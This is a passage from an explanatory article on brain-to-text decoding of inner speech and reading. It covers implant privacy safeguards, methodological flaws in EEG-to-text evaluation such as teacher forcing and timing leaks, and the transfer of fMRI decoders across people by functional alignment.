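In the other task, T15 and T16 saw a grid of 100 coloured shapes and had to count those of a particular kind and colour. Each grid contained 10 to 20 matching shapes. A decoder trained on instructed inner speech estimated the phonemes while they counted.

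The researchers could not pass these phonemes to their usual language model, because it had learned from ordinary text that "four" often follows "three" and might have produced a rising count from very weak evidence. They replaced it with a unigram model, which treats each word independently of its neighbours and so had no preference for "four" after "three". Because this model could output only the numbers from one to twenty, their appearance proves nothing, but any tendency for them to rise has to come from the recording.

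The decoded numbers rose by an average of 0.48 from one to the next for T15, and by 0.33 for T16. A perfect transcript of counting by ones would give 1. The researchers ran the same analysis on recordings of people silently saying ordinary sentences, joined to match the length of the counting trials, and found no rise.

The researchers also tried the usual large-vocabulary language model on the counting recordings. The counts went to at least ten, but the model produced an average of only 0.45 number words for T15 and 2.0 for T16. It produced almost none for ordinary sentences. An eavesdropper with this decoder might have guessed that T16 was counting, but could not have followed the count.

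### Free thought

The final tests came closest to what most people mean by mind reading. T15 and T16 saw on-screen prompts to think about verbal material, such as a favourite film quotation or song lyrics, or about their own lives, such as their morning routine. They also saw prompts to clear their minds.

For T15, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words after a verbal prompt and 5.8 after an instruction to clear his mind. For T16, the averages were 9.3 and 4.6. The difference suggests that the decoder responded to some kind of inner speech, but word counts don't measure whether the words were right. The decoder also produced several words when participants were supposed to be thinking of nothing, so either their minds were not clear or it produced words they were not thinking.

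Kunz and colleagues describe most of the decoded sentences as gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. They did not publish them, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they could not tell whether the text represented what the participants had thought. Readers therefore can't judge how bad the output was, but publishing it would have encouraged them to treat invented phrases as the two participants' thoughts. The researchers conclude that nobody could accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free-form thinking. They add that a private monologue may not consist of definite words, which could make it impossible to decode from the motor cortex.

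Inner speech leaves no outside record, and better electrodes would not change that. Jain (2026) argues in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* that researchers therefore cannot pair recordings with a person's spontaneous monologue or verify what people report afterwards. The arrow and counting tasks partly avoid this problem because the researchers knew what participants ought to be saying silently. For the same reason, those tasks show only that a decoder can detect words its operators already expect.

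### Two ways to keep inner speech out of the output

In the Texas fMRI study, participants could disrupt decoding by silently naming animals. Someone who depends on an implant to communicate cannot do that all day, so the device itself has to protect private words. Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to do this, one for implants that decode attempted speech and one for implants that decode inner speech.

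For attempted speech, the researchers trained the network on the usual recordings of attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes, and added recordings of inner speech labelled as silence. The network could use the motor-intent signal to tell the two kinds of speech apart. It largely stopped producing phonemes in response to inner speech, and its accuracy on attempted speech hardly changed.

The researchers have tested this only on stored recordings, not while someone was using the device. The inner speech in those recordings was also rehearsed from prompts, so the test does not show how the network would respond to spontaneous inner speech. The method would also let through words that people mutter to themselves, because they are trying to move their mouths even if they don't mean to communicate.

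This does not help someone who wants the device to decode inner speech. For those users, the researchers had the system print nothing until it detects a silent keyword, "chitty chitty bang bang". They chose the phrase because it has a complex sound and people rarely say it otherwise. T12 tested the system in real time on 80 trials, half of them with the keyword, and it responded correctly in 79 (98.75%).

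*Decoding inner speech brain signals*, a summary from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), says the system recognised the keyword more than 98% of the time. The figure in the study also counts trials in which the system correctly stayed silent. If the system misses a keyword, the user has to repeat it, but if it unlocks by mistake, it may reveal a private thought. If it revealed only 1% of inner sentences, a person who silently said 1,000 sentences in a day would have about ten exposed. With only 40 trials of each kind, the experiment cannot rule out a rate like that.

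Nor did unlocking the system make it accurate. In the same session it got 43% of words wrong, even with a 50-word vocabulary.

Both methods control what the device prints, not what it records. The second system has to process all of the user's inner speech to find the keyword, then discard most of the results. It protects the user from accidentally saying something aloud, but not from a person with access to the recordings.

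### The Qwen report

The recordings from this study are public. According to the Russian news article *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* ("Your thoughts are no longer only yours"; Antipov, 2026), other researchers, at RuxyTrace, connected the recordings to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from China. They trained a small network to convert signals from 128 electrodes into a list of numbers, which they inserted into the 18th of Qwen's 28 layers. They did not retrain Qwen or decode any phonemes first.

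The system, a language model built to process text, reproduced 21 of 100 sentences exactly and got one word wrong in another 23. It recognised about half the words overall, whereas the original study's decoders got between 67% and 86% right in real time with the same kind of 50-word vocabulary.

The headline says that Qwen has learned to read inner speech, and a line below it says the AI needed only 50 words to look into the human brain. Those 50 words were the entire vocabulary, which made the task much easier. Kunz and colleagues had also shown participants each sentence and asked them to repeat it silently, so the sentences were not private thoughts. The article itself includes more caveats. The method needs about 1,000 recordings from the particular person, who must deliberately form sentences from the known words, and RuxyTrace worked only with stored data.

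RuxyTrace also checked for lucky guesses by giving the system recordings that belonged to other sentences, and none of the outputs matched the original sentence exactly. This is good evidence that the 21 exact matches came from the brain recordings. It is weaker evidence for the claim that half the words were right, because a language model choosing among 50 common words would get some right with any recording.

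In the most informative test, the system had to choose which of four descriptions matched the meaning of a sentence. It was right 62% of the time when it wrote out the sentence first, but only 25% of the time without that step, which is no better than guessing. It could apparently work out the meaning only from words it had already decoded. That would make sense if electrodes in the speech motor cortex mainly record how words sound, but the failure could also come from how RuxyTrace connected the signals to Qwen.

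Antipov also reports a test of the keyword. The system blocked all 33 recordings it was supposed to block, but unlocked for only 35 of the 47 that contained the keyword. It was right 85% of the time, less often than the original, although all its errors were failures to unlock, which are safer than failures to block. Blocking all 33 recordings is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

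### Typing without surgery

Surgery limits who can use an implant, and several groups are trying to get comparable results from outside the head. The best known system is Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typing. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, with recordings from 35 healthy volunteers. According to i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences*, 20 of them had EEG sessions and 20 had MEG sessions, including five who did both. The volunteers typed Spanish sentences on a keyboard without magnetic parts.

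*Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* describes the task in more detail. Participants memorised a sentence of five to eight words, waited briefly, and typed it without seeing the result. A neural network estimated each character from the brain activity, and a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia corrected the sequence. The decoder learned from activity that accompanied the participants' finger movements, so the system did not read thoughts, despite the paper's title.

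MEG worked much better than EEG, with average character error rates of 32% and 67% respectively in the preprint. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives 29% and 65%, and reports that *Nature Neuroscience* has since published the study. At a 29% character error rate, a five-letter word would come out intact only 18% of the time (0.71⁵) if errors were independent.

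Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) improved on this with a second version, described in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. They recorded fewer people for longer, with nine participants typing for 10 hours each and producing about 22,000 sentences. The new system dropped the hand-built steps for finding events in the recording and used a large language model adapted to brain data. Its average word error rate was 39%. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports word accuracy of 78% for the best participant and an average of 61%, compared with 8% for other methods that don't require surgery.

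Much of the gain seems to come from more data. *Text Without Typing* reports that the character error rate of the part that reads the brain signals fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to about 25% with 90 hours, and had not levelled off. Combining data from different participants also helped, lowering the median participant's word error rate from 66.5% with a system trained on that person alone to 47.8% with one trained on all nine people.

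The paper says Brain2Qwerty approaches a level of accuracy once thought exclusive to implants. That is fair for inner speech, which implants decoded with error rates of 26% to 54% on a large vocabulary. But Brain2Qwerty is not close to the 2.5% error rate that Harrell's implant achieved with attempted speech. The comparison also favours Brain2Qwerty because its participants had healthy hands and a keyboard, while the implant users were paralysed.

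The Next Web (2026) also points out that the people who most need the device cannot type, so they cannot produce the data it learns from. Recordings of attempted typing might work instead. Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026) reports on a device that turns brain activity into text while people with paralysis try to type, so the intention to press a key can evidently remain when the movement is lost. It is unknown whether a scanner outside the head could detect that intention well enough.

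The MEG scanner fills a room. The Decoder says that Meta's team hopes to use portable sensors that work at room temperature, and that half the usual number of sensors worked nearly as well. Meta describes the second version as able to decode sentences in real time, but The Next Web says the models produce no text until a full typing session is finished.

EEG is cheaper and more portable, and it may be capable of more than its poor results with typing suggest. Jain recorded one person for about 49 hours with a 19-electrode EEG headset while about 240,000 words from a story appeared one at a time. A program ranked possible words by how well they matched the recording, and the right word was in the top ten more often than chance. Accuracy kept improving with more data.

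Silent reading is an imperfect substitute for inner speech because the reader also sees each word, so the decoder may respond to the word's shape. Jain changed the typography on every trial to reduce this effect, and found that removing the electrodes nearest the visual areas cut the gain from decoding individual words by about a third. Part of the score also didn't come from brain activity, because one version of the decoder had learned to use a word's position in the sequence as a clue.

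## Do the words come from the brain or from the language model?

The silent-reading decoder that Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain built got part of its score from each word's position in the sequence rather than from brain activity. Other decoders get nearly all of their score from similar clues. The problem is hardest to notice when a decoder contains a large language model, because the output is fluent whether or not the recording contributed to it. In the lake example, a scan with no information left the language model's preference for the boat unchanged.

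Training can even produce a decoder whose output does not depend on the recording at all. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to bring its output closer to the correct text. A language model can get much closer without any brain data, by learning the usual subjects, phrases and sentence lengths of the training material. Finding words in a noisy recording is far harder, and if early attempts to use the recording only add errors, training will reduce the recording's influence. The finished decoder then produces text in the style of whatever the participants read.

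### The EEG-to-text dispute

In 2022 Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji published an influential decoder that turned EEG recordings of people reading into unrestricted text. The recordings came from ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking data from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The eye tracker shows when a reader looked at each word, and software reduces the EEG from that period to 840 numbers. A neural network converts these numbers into input for BART, a pretrained language model, which writes the sentence.

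Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested whether this decoder needed the EEG. They trained one version on the real recordings and another on random numbers of the same length, then tested each version on both. They also ran every test with and without teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words as it predicts the next one. The table shows the BLEU-1 scores in percent.

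| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.7 | 14.2 |

A decoder that had learned to read EEG would do best in the top row and fail in the row below it. This decoder did equally well in both, so it was not using the recordings. The version trained on random numbers scored slightly higher, even though it could not have learned anything about brains.

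Jo and colleagues repeated the tests with two other language models, PEGASUS and T5. Without teacher forcing, T5 scored 16.6% when they trained and tested it on EEG, and 15.5% when they used random numbers for both. With a different selection of ZuCo recordings, the gap was half a point. Scores for different combinations involving random numbers varied by about as much, so these gaps are very weak evidence that T5 used the EEG.

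### How teacher forcing leaks the answer

Teacher forcing makes sense during training. Without it, one early mistake could send the rest of a practice sentence off course, and the model would learn little from it. In a test, it gives away most of the answer:

1. The decoder receives the recording and the correct words up to some point in the sentence.
2. It predicts the next word, and the test program stores that prediction for scoring.
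3. The program then gives the decoder the correct word, whether or not the prediction was right.
4. These steps repeat until the true sentence ends.

One of the film reviews contains the sentence "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." With teacher forcing, the decoder trained and tested on EEG produced "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one". The decoder trained and tested on random numbers produced exactly the same string. It is nonsense as a sentence, but its words line up with the original:

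| Correct words the decoder had received | Its prediction | True next word |
|---|---|---|
| It's not a | bad | particularly |
| It's not a particularly | good | good |
| It's not a particularly good | movie | film |
| … good film, but | it | neither |
| … good film, but neither | is | is |
| … neither is it a monsterous | one | one |

A language model can guess "good" after "not a particularly" without a brain recording. If the decoder then wrongly guesses "movie", the error doesn't affect later predictions, because the decoder receives the true word, "film", before it continues. It also makes one prediction for each true word, so its output automatically has about the right length.

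Without teacher forcing, the EEG decoder's output for the same sentence was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". The random-number decoder's output was about a man who studied political science at the University of Virginia. Both outputs are fluent, but neither is related to the film. Many outputs began with "He was", probably because so many of the Wikipedia sentences come from biographies.

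Individual examples can still look impressive. One target sentence gave the dates of an American politician who died in 1993. With teacher forcing, the EEG decoder got that year right and the random-number decoder wrote 1977. But the two decoders' average scores were practically the same, so the random-number decoder must have had its own lucky guesses on other sentences, and we can't conclude from this pair alone that the year came from the brain.

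Some researchers disclosed the practice. Yiqun Duan, the lead author of the paper on another decoder, DeWave, stated with his colleagues that they used teacher forcing to keep errors from accumulating. Duan later co-wrote the critique with Jo. Scores obtained with teacher forcing measure how well a model guesses the next word of a known text. They can't show how well a device would work for someone who cannot speak, because nobody would know the correct words to supply.

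The critique shows that these models did not use the EEG, but EEG may still contain information about language. A decoder might miss a real signal because it had too little data or a poor design. Researchers can test whether this is happening with a positive control, in which they add a signal of known strength and see whether the decoder detects it. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026) examines this question for speech decoding from EEG.

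### EEG-to-text since 2024

The survey *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) lists five more papers that may have the same flaws. Newer decoders have dropped teacher forcing, but they may still not use the EEG. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested one such decoder, GLIM, on random numbers, and it still wrote fluent sentences beginning with "He was".

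Wang and colleagues also found that the usual score, BLEU-1, can rank decoders in the wrong order. Without teacher forcing, Wang and Ji's decoder wrote the same sentence for every recording, yet it scored 11.9%, compared with 7.8% for GLIM and 9.0% for SemKey, the team's new decoder. A sentence full of common words can score well because it shares some words with almost any other sentence. The team then checked whether each output was closer in meaning to the right sentence than to 23 others. Wang and Ji's decoder was right 4.2% of the time, the same as chance, while GLIM reached 10.7% and SemKey 16.2%.

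SemKey first uses the EEG to estimate a few general properties of the text, including whether it is a film review or a Wikipedia sentence. Participants read the two types in separate tasks, so the recordings might differ for reasons unrelated to language. But perfectly distinguishing reviews from Wikipedia sentences would raise the score only to about 8%, so SemKey probably extracts something more. Its output is still useless as a transcript because it contains fewer than 3% of the meaningful words in the true sentences.

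SemKey produced gibberish when given random numbers, which Wang and colleagues take as proof that it depends on the EEG. This is weaker evidence than Jo's comparison because Wang and colleagues did not retrain SemKey on random numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that a network can fail on noise merely because it is unlike the training data.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, blame the data more than the decoders. They tested eight models on ZuCo and again found no reliable difference between results with EEG and results with noise. They then built a new benchmark, COFETT, in which participants read Chinese sentences word by word and silently recalled them. Seven volunteers did five days of meditation training, and the two who did best on an attention test went on to eight days of recording. They repeated each sentence four times in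 the first half of the experiment and 16 times in the second, so that a model could learn which EEG features stay the same across repetitions.

The models now turned the EEG into a list of numbers instead of text, and the researchers measured its correlation with a list that represented the sentence's meaning. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 for real EEG and between 0.01 and 0.07 for noise. When the researchers scored written text, the best model again did about as well with noise (a BLEU-1 of 16.0%) as with EEG (16.2%).

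The higher correlations suggest that EEG contains some usable information, but the test is easier than the title implies. The participants' training and test recordings came from different sessions but covered the same sentences. Adding training sentences that were not in the test did not help, so the model may only have learned to recognise familiar sentences. The noise baseline is also odd. For all eight models, the paper gives the same noise correlation on COFETT as on ZuCo, to two decimal places of a percent, although COFETT is in Chinese and ZuCo is in English. If the researchers did not run the noise test separately on COFETT, the gap between EEG and noise is hard to interpret.

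In their silent-reading study from the same year, Marquardt and colleagues checked more carefully where their score came from. The score is how much more often the right word was in the decoder's top ten with the real recordings than with shuffled ones. The most elaborate version of the decoder scored 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers replaced each recording with another from the same passage of about 600 words, it still scored 5.9 points. Those points came from recognising the passage, since the recordings no longer belonged to the words.

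A stricter test compared only words from the same passage, which reduced the lead to 7.8 points. When the researchers removed all the EEG and gave the decoder only each word's position, it still led by 2.7 points, because topics shift in a regular way over the course of a story. EEG from earlier words added 1.9 points, and EEG from the current word added 3.1. A simpler decoder that handled each word separately, without position information, led by 7.5 points, all from the current word's EEG.

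So EEG does contain information about individual words during reading, though much less than the 19.8 points suggest. Even the smaller figures, which come from one person, are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best stage of training using the same data that produced the scores.

### When timing gives away the word

Researchers have accidentally given decoders other clues besides positions. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found a larger leak in a method that several groups had adopted for decoding heard words from MEG. Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues published the method in 2025. For each word, it extracts a three-second piece of the recording, beginning when the word starts. A network then processes all the pieces from a sentence together.

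People say several words in three seconds, so the three-second pieces of recording overlap. If one word starts 0.2 seconds after another, its piece contains most of the same signal, shifted by 0.2 seconds. A network can infer how long the first word lasted from the shift that makes the two pieces match. "The" is shorter than "hospital", so the duration narrows down the options without any information from the brain.

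Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on one person's MEG recordings, using the 50 most frequent words and giving each word equal weight in the score. The network identified 22.3% of words from real MEG and 22.0% from an artificial signal with no brain activity. When they gave it only the intervals between words, it scored 22.9%. When it processed each word separately using real MEG, it scored 9.5%. This last score is the better estimate of what the network could learn from the brain, and is well above the 2% expected from guessing.

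Further evidence comes from the nine datasets in the original study. In two of them, participants read words presented at a constant pace, so the timing provided no information about the words. Processing the words together helped in the other seven datasets but not in these two.

Typing could similarly leak information through the intervals between keystrokes. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran their artificial-signal test on the first version of Meta's Brain2Qwerty and found that timing explained little of its accuracy. The second version does not receive pieces of the recording aligned to keystrokes, so this leak does not apply to it.

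The length of a sentence can also be a clue. Programs usually process several recordings at once and pad the shorter ones with blanks, which show where each recording ends. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a decoder given random noise with the original lengths still chose the right next word 66.3% of the time. With pieces of fixed length, MEG recordings could still be matched to the right audio better than chance in two datasets, so the signal was real but the length clue had exaggerated it.

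### Familiar sentences and slow drift

Information about the test answers can also reach a decoder through its training data, a problem researchers call data leakage. In the simplest case, the same sentence appears in both training and testing, so the decoder only has to pick the stored sentence that fits best. Jo and colleagues avoided this by splitting ZuCo by sentence. Yang and colleagues warn that holding out a participant is not enough, because the new person may have read the same sentences as everyone else.

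Unfamiliar sentences can also leak information if they come from a familiar recording. Brain recordings drift as people tire, electrodes move and contact with the skin changes, so recordings made close together resemble each other, a property called autocorrelation. Zhang and colleagues measured this in COFETT, where timing affected similarity more than the sentence did. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar EEG, recordings of different sentences made close together averaged 21.5, while recordings of the same sentence on different days averaged 18.3.

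Neighbouring sentences in a story tend to be about the same thing. If a researcher cuts an hour of EEG into short pieces and picks some at random for testing, most of them will have close neighbours in the training data, with similar EEG and a similar topic. A decoder could then learn to recognise when a piece was recorded and still appear to have decoded its topic from the person's thoughts. Testing on whole stories or sessions left out of training removes this clue.

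Drift can make shuffled recordings a misleading baseline. If a researcher shuffles recordings across the entire experiment, the real ones may score higher only because they come from the right session. Marquardt and colleagues made a tougher comparison by swapping recordings within a passage. A researcher could also shift the whole recording in time relative to the text, which preserves the drift but breaks the link between each word and its recording.

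### Eyes, faces and muscles

A decoder can rely entirely on signals from a person's head without decoding language. In a 2019 experiment that Marquardt and colleagues describe, Ling and colleagues decoded 80 words from EEG during silent reading. Their accuracy in telling two words apart depended on how similar the words looked, not on how similar their meanings were. More recently, Csaky and colleagues decoded five words with 30% to 40% accuracy during silent reading, mostly from activity in the visual part of the brain. When the same person said the words inwardly, accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing.

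Varying the typography cannot remove this clue, since "dog" and "hippopotamus" look different in any font. Marquardt and colleagues therefore plan to test whether a decoder trained on reading also works when people listen. If it does, the shape of the words cannot explain how it decodes them.

Eye movements are another problem when people read whole sentences, as in ZuCo, because they change the voltages on the scalp. Marquardt and colleagues showed one word at a time in the same place, which avoids most of these movements. Speaking creates strong electrical signals in the face and jaw muscles, and people can make small mouth movements even when they are supposed to be silent.

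No cleaning method is certain to remove eye and muscle signals from EEG. A more direct check is to record the eyes and facial muscles separately and test how well a decoder works with those recordings alone. Muscle signals would be welcome in a communication device if they made it more accurate, but a study that describes its results as brain decoding has to show what the brain signals add.

### Choosing a fair baseline

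Random guessing is often too weak a baseline. Suvakovic and colleagues connected fMRI scans to Llama 3.2, a language model, and had it pick the next word of a story from 100 options. It was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When they replaced every scan with zeros, it was still right about 43% of the time. The model also received a few preceding words, which were apparently enough to rule out most of the alternatives.

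A noise test can also be too easy to beat. After removing the timing clue, Jayalath and Parker Jones built a new decoder and tried it on 100 short sentences a patient might need, using a 92-word vocabulary. They combined five MEG recordings of each word with a language model and compared the result with several alternatives.

| What the decoder used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
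| MEG alone | 74.3% |
| Language model and random noise | 97.1% |
| Language model and MEG recordings of the wrong words | 88.3% |
| Language model and the correct MEG recordings | 36.6% |

Compared with using the language model alone, adding the brain recordings cuts the error rate by 37 percentage points, which is a large contribution from the brain. The cut is about 60 points when compared with random noise, but that overstates the brain's contribution because the language model does worse with noise than with no recording at all. The older method that processed words together had an error rate of 79.4% in this test even with the language model's help, which is worse than the language model alone.

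The new decoder is some way from practical use. The participant was listening, not trying to communicate, and the researchers assembled the sentences from separate recordings of single words. The program was also given the start time of each word and the number of words. Much of the accuracy depended on instructing the language model that the messages came from a patient, since the error rate was 55.2% with a general instruction.

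Text generated without a recording is a better baseline if it has the right length, because longer text has more chances to match the original. In *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024), the researchers estimated from the fMRI scans how many characters to write. They then had a language model write that many characters without using the scans to choose the words, and counted how often its text scored at least as well as the decoder's. *BrainLLM* (2023) compared its decoder with a language model given only the preceding text and with a version of the decoder given scans from other moments. The second comparison tests whether the decoder needs the correct scan or has improved merely because it was trained on similar text.

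### What a convincing claim must show

The checklist below collects these controls. Most of it applies to any system that describes a hidden state in fluent prose, including verbalizers that describe AI activations.

| What researchers should show | What else could explain the score |
|---|---|
| The decoder receives no correct words, and no timings or lengths that a real user's device would lack | Teacher forcing, word duration, sentence length |
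| It beats the best version that researchers can train without brain data | The language-model prior |
| It beats recordings swapped within the same session and passage | Topic, position, slow drift |
| It works on new sentences or stories, recorded in new sessions | Memorised text, familiar recordings |
| Signals from the eyes and muscles, or the sight or sound of the words, do not account for the result | Movement and perception |
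| The output identifies the right text among similar ones, or lets a reader answer questions about it | Generic sentences that share common words |
| The result holds for new participants, and researchers report all of them | Luck and selective reporting |

The Texas fMRI decoder meets several of these requirements. It generated its own text about stories that were new to it. Yang and colleagues note that its performance fell to chance when the researchers used random scores instead of scores for how well each candidate matched the scan. When they erased the text generated so far, the decoder went off course briefly and then recovered, which it could only do by using the scans. People who read its output could also answer questions about the original stories. The main weakness is that the first study had only three participants.

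The evidence that the words come from the brain is strongest for implants that decode attempted speech. Researchers often report how accurately the device identifies phonemes before a language model corrects them, which shows directly what the brain signals contribute. Casey Harrell's implant also correctly decoded 97.5% of the words he wanted to say, which a language model could not have done by guessing. The evidence is weaker for inner speech. The counting test by Kunz and colleagues ruled out the language model as the source of the rising numbers, but their tests of whole sentences were small and used sentences the participants had just read.

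Decoders of inner speech from EEG perform worst. Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 audit in which Tates and colleagues rebuilt existing decoders and tested them on several datasets. On average, the decoders did better than chance for only 36% of the participants in a dataset, and were less accurate than the original papers had reported.

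## Why does a decoder trained on one person fail on another?

Even a decoder that passes these checks normally works for only one person. The Texas team trained a separate fMRI decoder for each participant, and decoders trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. NIH concluded in 2023 that a decoder could work only for the person whose scans had trained it. Tang and Huth have since partly overcome this limit, which could help patients but also raises privacy concerns.

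### Why anatomy is a poor guide

A decoder's weights are tied to particular voxels in one person's brain, so using them on a second person requires matching voxels between the two brains. The traditional method matches them by anatomy: software stretches and shifts each brain image until its folds line up with those of a standard brain, then treats voxels in the same position as equivalent.

This is good enough for locating broad regions. But *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) explains that people have the same set of specialised regions but not in exactly the same arrangement, and that the regions that represent meaning vary more than those for sensation or movement. The paper's maps of individual brains show separate areas for words about social life, mental states, violence and people. Towards the front of the brain, the areas break up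 into an intricate patchwork. The voxels are only 2.6 millimetres wide, so a small shift can put a decoder's weights for one kind of meaning on a patch that responds to another.

In *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans from five people who listened to the same Mandarin news broadcasts. The patterns of activity were visibly different, and the recordings clustered by person when plotted by similarity. Most fMRI studies train a decoder on one person at a time because of this variability, according to *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023).

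### Matching voxels by what they respond to

Functional alignment learns a map between two people's brain responses from how both respond to the same material, without using position. Researchers first applied it to human fMRI in 2011, under the name "hyperalignment".

A small invented example shows why it can succeed where anatomy fails. Suppose a reference person, whose decoder already exists, has a voxel that responds to talk of family. The new person has no voxel like it. Their voxel A responds to both families and places, and their voxel B responds only to places. Both people hear the same story:

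| Moment in the story | New person's voxel A | New person's voxel B | Reference person's voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family quarrel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A walk down a street | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A family quarrel in a street | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the reference voxel and voxel A were in the same position, anatomical matching would pair them, and the decoder would detect a family whenever the story mentioned a street. But subtracting B from A gives 1, 0 and 1, which is exactly the reference voxel's activity. A regression can find these weights, 1 for A and −1 for B, from the activity values alone, without any information about the story's subject.

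Real recordings are noisy and involve thousands of voxels, but the calculation has the same form. Tang and Huth used it to transfer decoders in four steps:

1. The new person and the reference person take in the same material in the scanner, either spoken stories or silent films.
2. For each of the reference person's voxels, a linear regression learns to predict the activity from the new person's voxels. Together these regressions form a converter.
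3. The new person hears a story that played no part in training the converter or the decoder. The converter turns each scan into an estimate of the scan that the reference person would have produced.
4. The reference person's decoder, which learned from 10 hours of that person's own scans, turns the estimate into text.

Each of the study's three participants took a turn as the new person while the other two served as references. The researchers combined the two reference decoders' predictions to reduce the effect of either brain's quirks.

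With 70 minutes of shared material, the transferred decoder scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance using stories and 8.3 using silent films. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own story scans scored 15.3. The transferred decoder therefore scored 60% or 54% as far above chance, with less than an eighth of the scanning time. These percentages compare scores, not the number of correct words, and the researchers describe the transferred decoder's text as less precise and less consistent.

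A decoder trained on ten hours of someone's own data is a demanding comparison for a transferred decoder. A patient who can manage only an hour in the scanner would have to choose between a transferred decoder and one trained on that hour alone. Tang and Huth also made this comparison, using roughly 8 to 128 minutes of stories and 8 to 64 minutes of films, and the transferred decoders did better.

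*Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, the journal version, was published in *Current Biology* in 2025. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* quotes some of the output. A speaker in the test story says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and knows this isn't what she wants. The decoder, aligned using films, produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by a complaint about having to take orders. The output conveys her dislike of the job, and taking orders suits a waitress, but it never mentions a restaurant or ice cream. Because this example was published, it is also likely to be one of the better ones.

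### What the silent films add

The film result is the more surprising of the two because the converter learned without any language data. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People with Aphasia* (Scientific Frontline, 2025), a reprint of the university's press release, quotes a researcher who explains that the decoder reads "representations of something above the level of language".

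As in the team's earlier film tests, participants may have silently narrated what they saw, and the converter could have learned from this inner speech. This would hardly matter for healthy participants, since the decoder works either way. But it could matter a great deal for people with aphasia, whom the method is meant to help, because some of them cannot narrate a film. Encouragingly, Tang and Huth report using functional alignment to map the representation of meaning in people with aphasia after a stroke. The method makes no assumptions about anatomy, so it can still map healthy regions when others are damaged.

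### Twenty-four minutes instead of five hours

The 2026 paper applies the same idea to encoding models. Here the converter runs in the opposite direction, from the reference people's voxels to the new person's. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives a model of the new person:

(word features → reference voxels) × (reference voxels → new person's voxels) = (word features → new person's voxels)

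The advantage comes from reusing what was learned about the reference voxels. Twenty-four minutes of stories contain few words about illness, for example, so a model trained on those minutes alone can learn little about which voxels respond to illness. But if the activity of one of the new person's voxels rises and falls with that of a group of reference voxels during those minutes, the model can treat it as sharing their other responses, including those that took five hours of scanning to establish.

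Tang and Huth tested this on four healthy people, using each in turn as the new person. They compared the results with a model trained on five hours of that person's data from different stories. A model trained on only 24 minutes of the person's own data could separate concrete from abstract concepts, but it labelled the areas for mental states, violence and people all as "social". The transferred model, using the same 24 minutes, recovered most of the detail.

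They also used the models to predict each voxel's response to 10,470 words, then compared the 20 words that each model predicted would produce the strongest responses. Transferred models could share over 10% of those words, or about two of the 20, with the five-hour model, compared with 0.19% for guessing. Even two good models can easily choose different words, because many words have similar meanings.

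Transferred models still had an advantage when the new person had supplied more than three hours of story data, although the advantage shrank as the hours increased. Using more data from each reference person helped, and so did using more reference people, though most of the gain from adding people came with the second person. The study used at most three reference people, and all four participants were between 22 and 38. Tang and Huth recommend a larger and more varied group, because the converter can only represent a new brain as a mixture of the reference brains.

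These experiments produced maps and predictions of brain activity, not text. They are relevant to decoding because the Texas decoder depends on an encoding model, but they do not show that 24 minutes would be enough for readable sentences.

### Anatomy still has some use

Other laboratories have also found that functional alignment works better than anatomical alignment. Michalke (2025), in *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment*, compared the two on an easier language task. A program trained on other people's scans had to distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words, such as articles.

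Anatomy may still help to align brains, however. In *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data*, Jeganathan, Paton and colleagues (2024) aligned the brains of 80 people using their responses to an hour of films. A program then used scans from some of them to work out which of 18 things another person was doing, such as moving the left hand or looking at faces. It did best when the alignment combined anatomy with the responses to films. In noisy recordings, two distant voxels can appear to match by chance, and anatomy helps to rule out such matches. Anatomy would be a less reliable guide after a stroke, so the combined method may work less well on damaged brains than on healthy ones.

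Jeganathan and colleagues also found that a common way of testing alignment inflated its accuracy. Many studies align everyone to a template, an average of many people's responses, and then test the alignment on the same people whose data went into the template. Jeganathan and colleagues recommend testing on people whose data was not used to build it. Tang and Huth's transfer studies avoid this problem because they map one person's voxels directly to another's, without a template.

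### More hours or more people?

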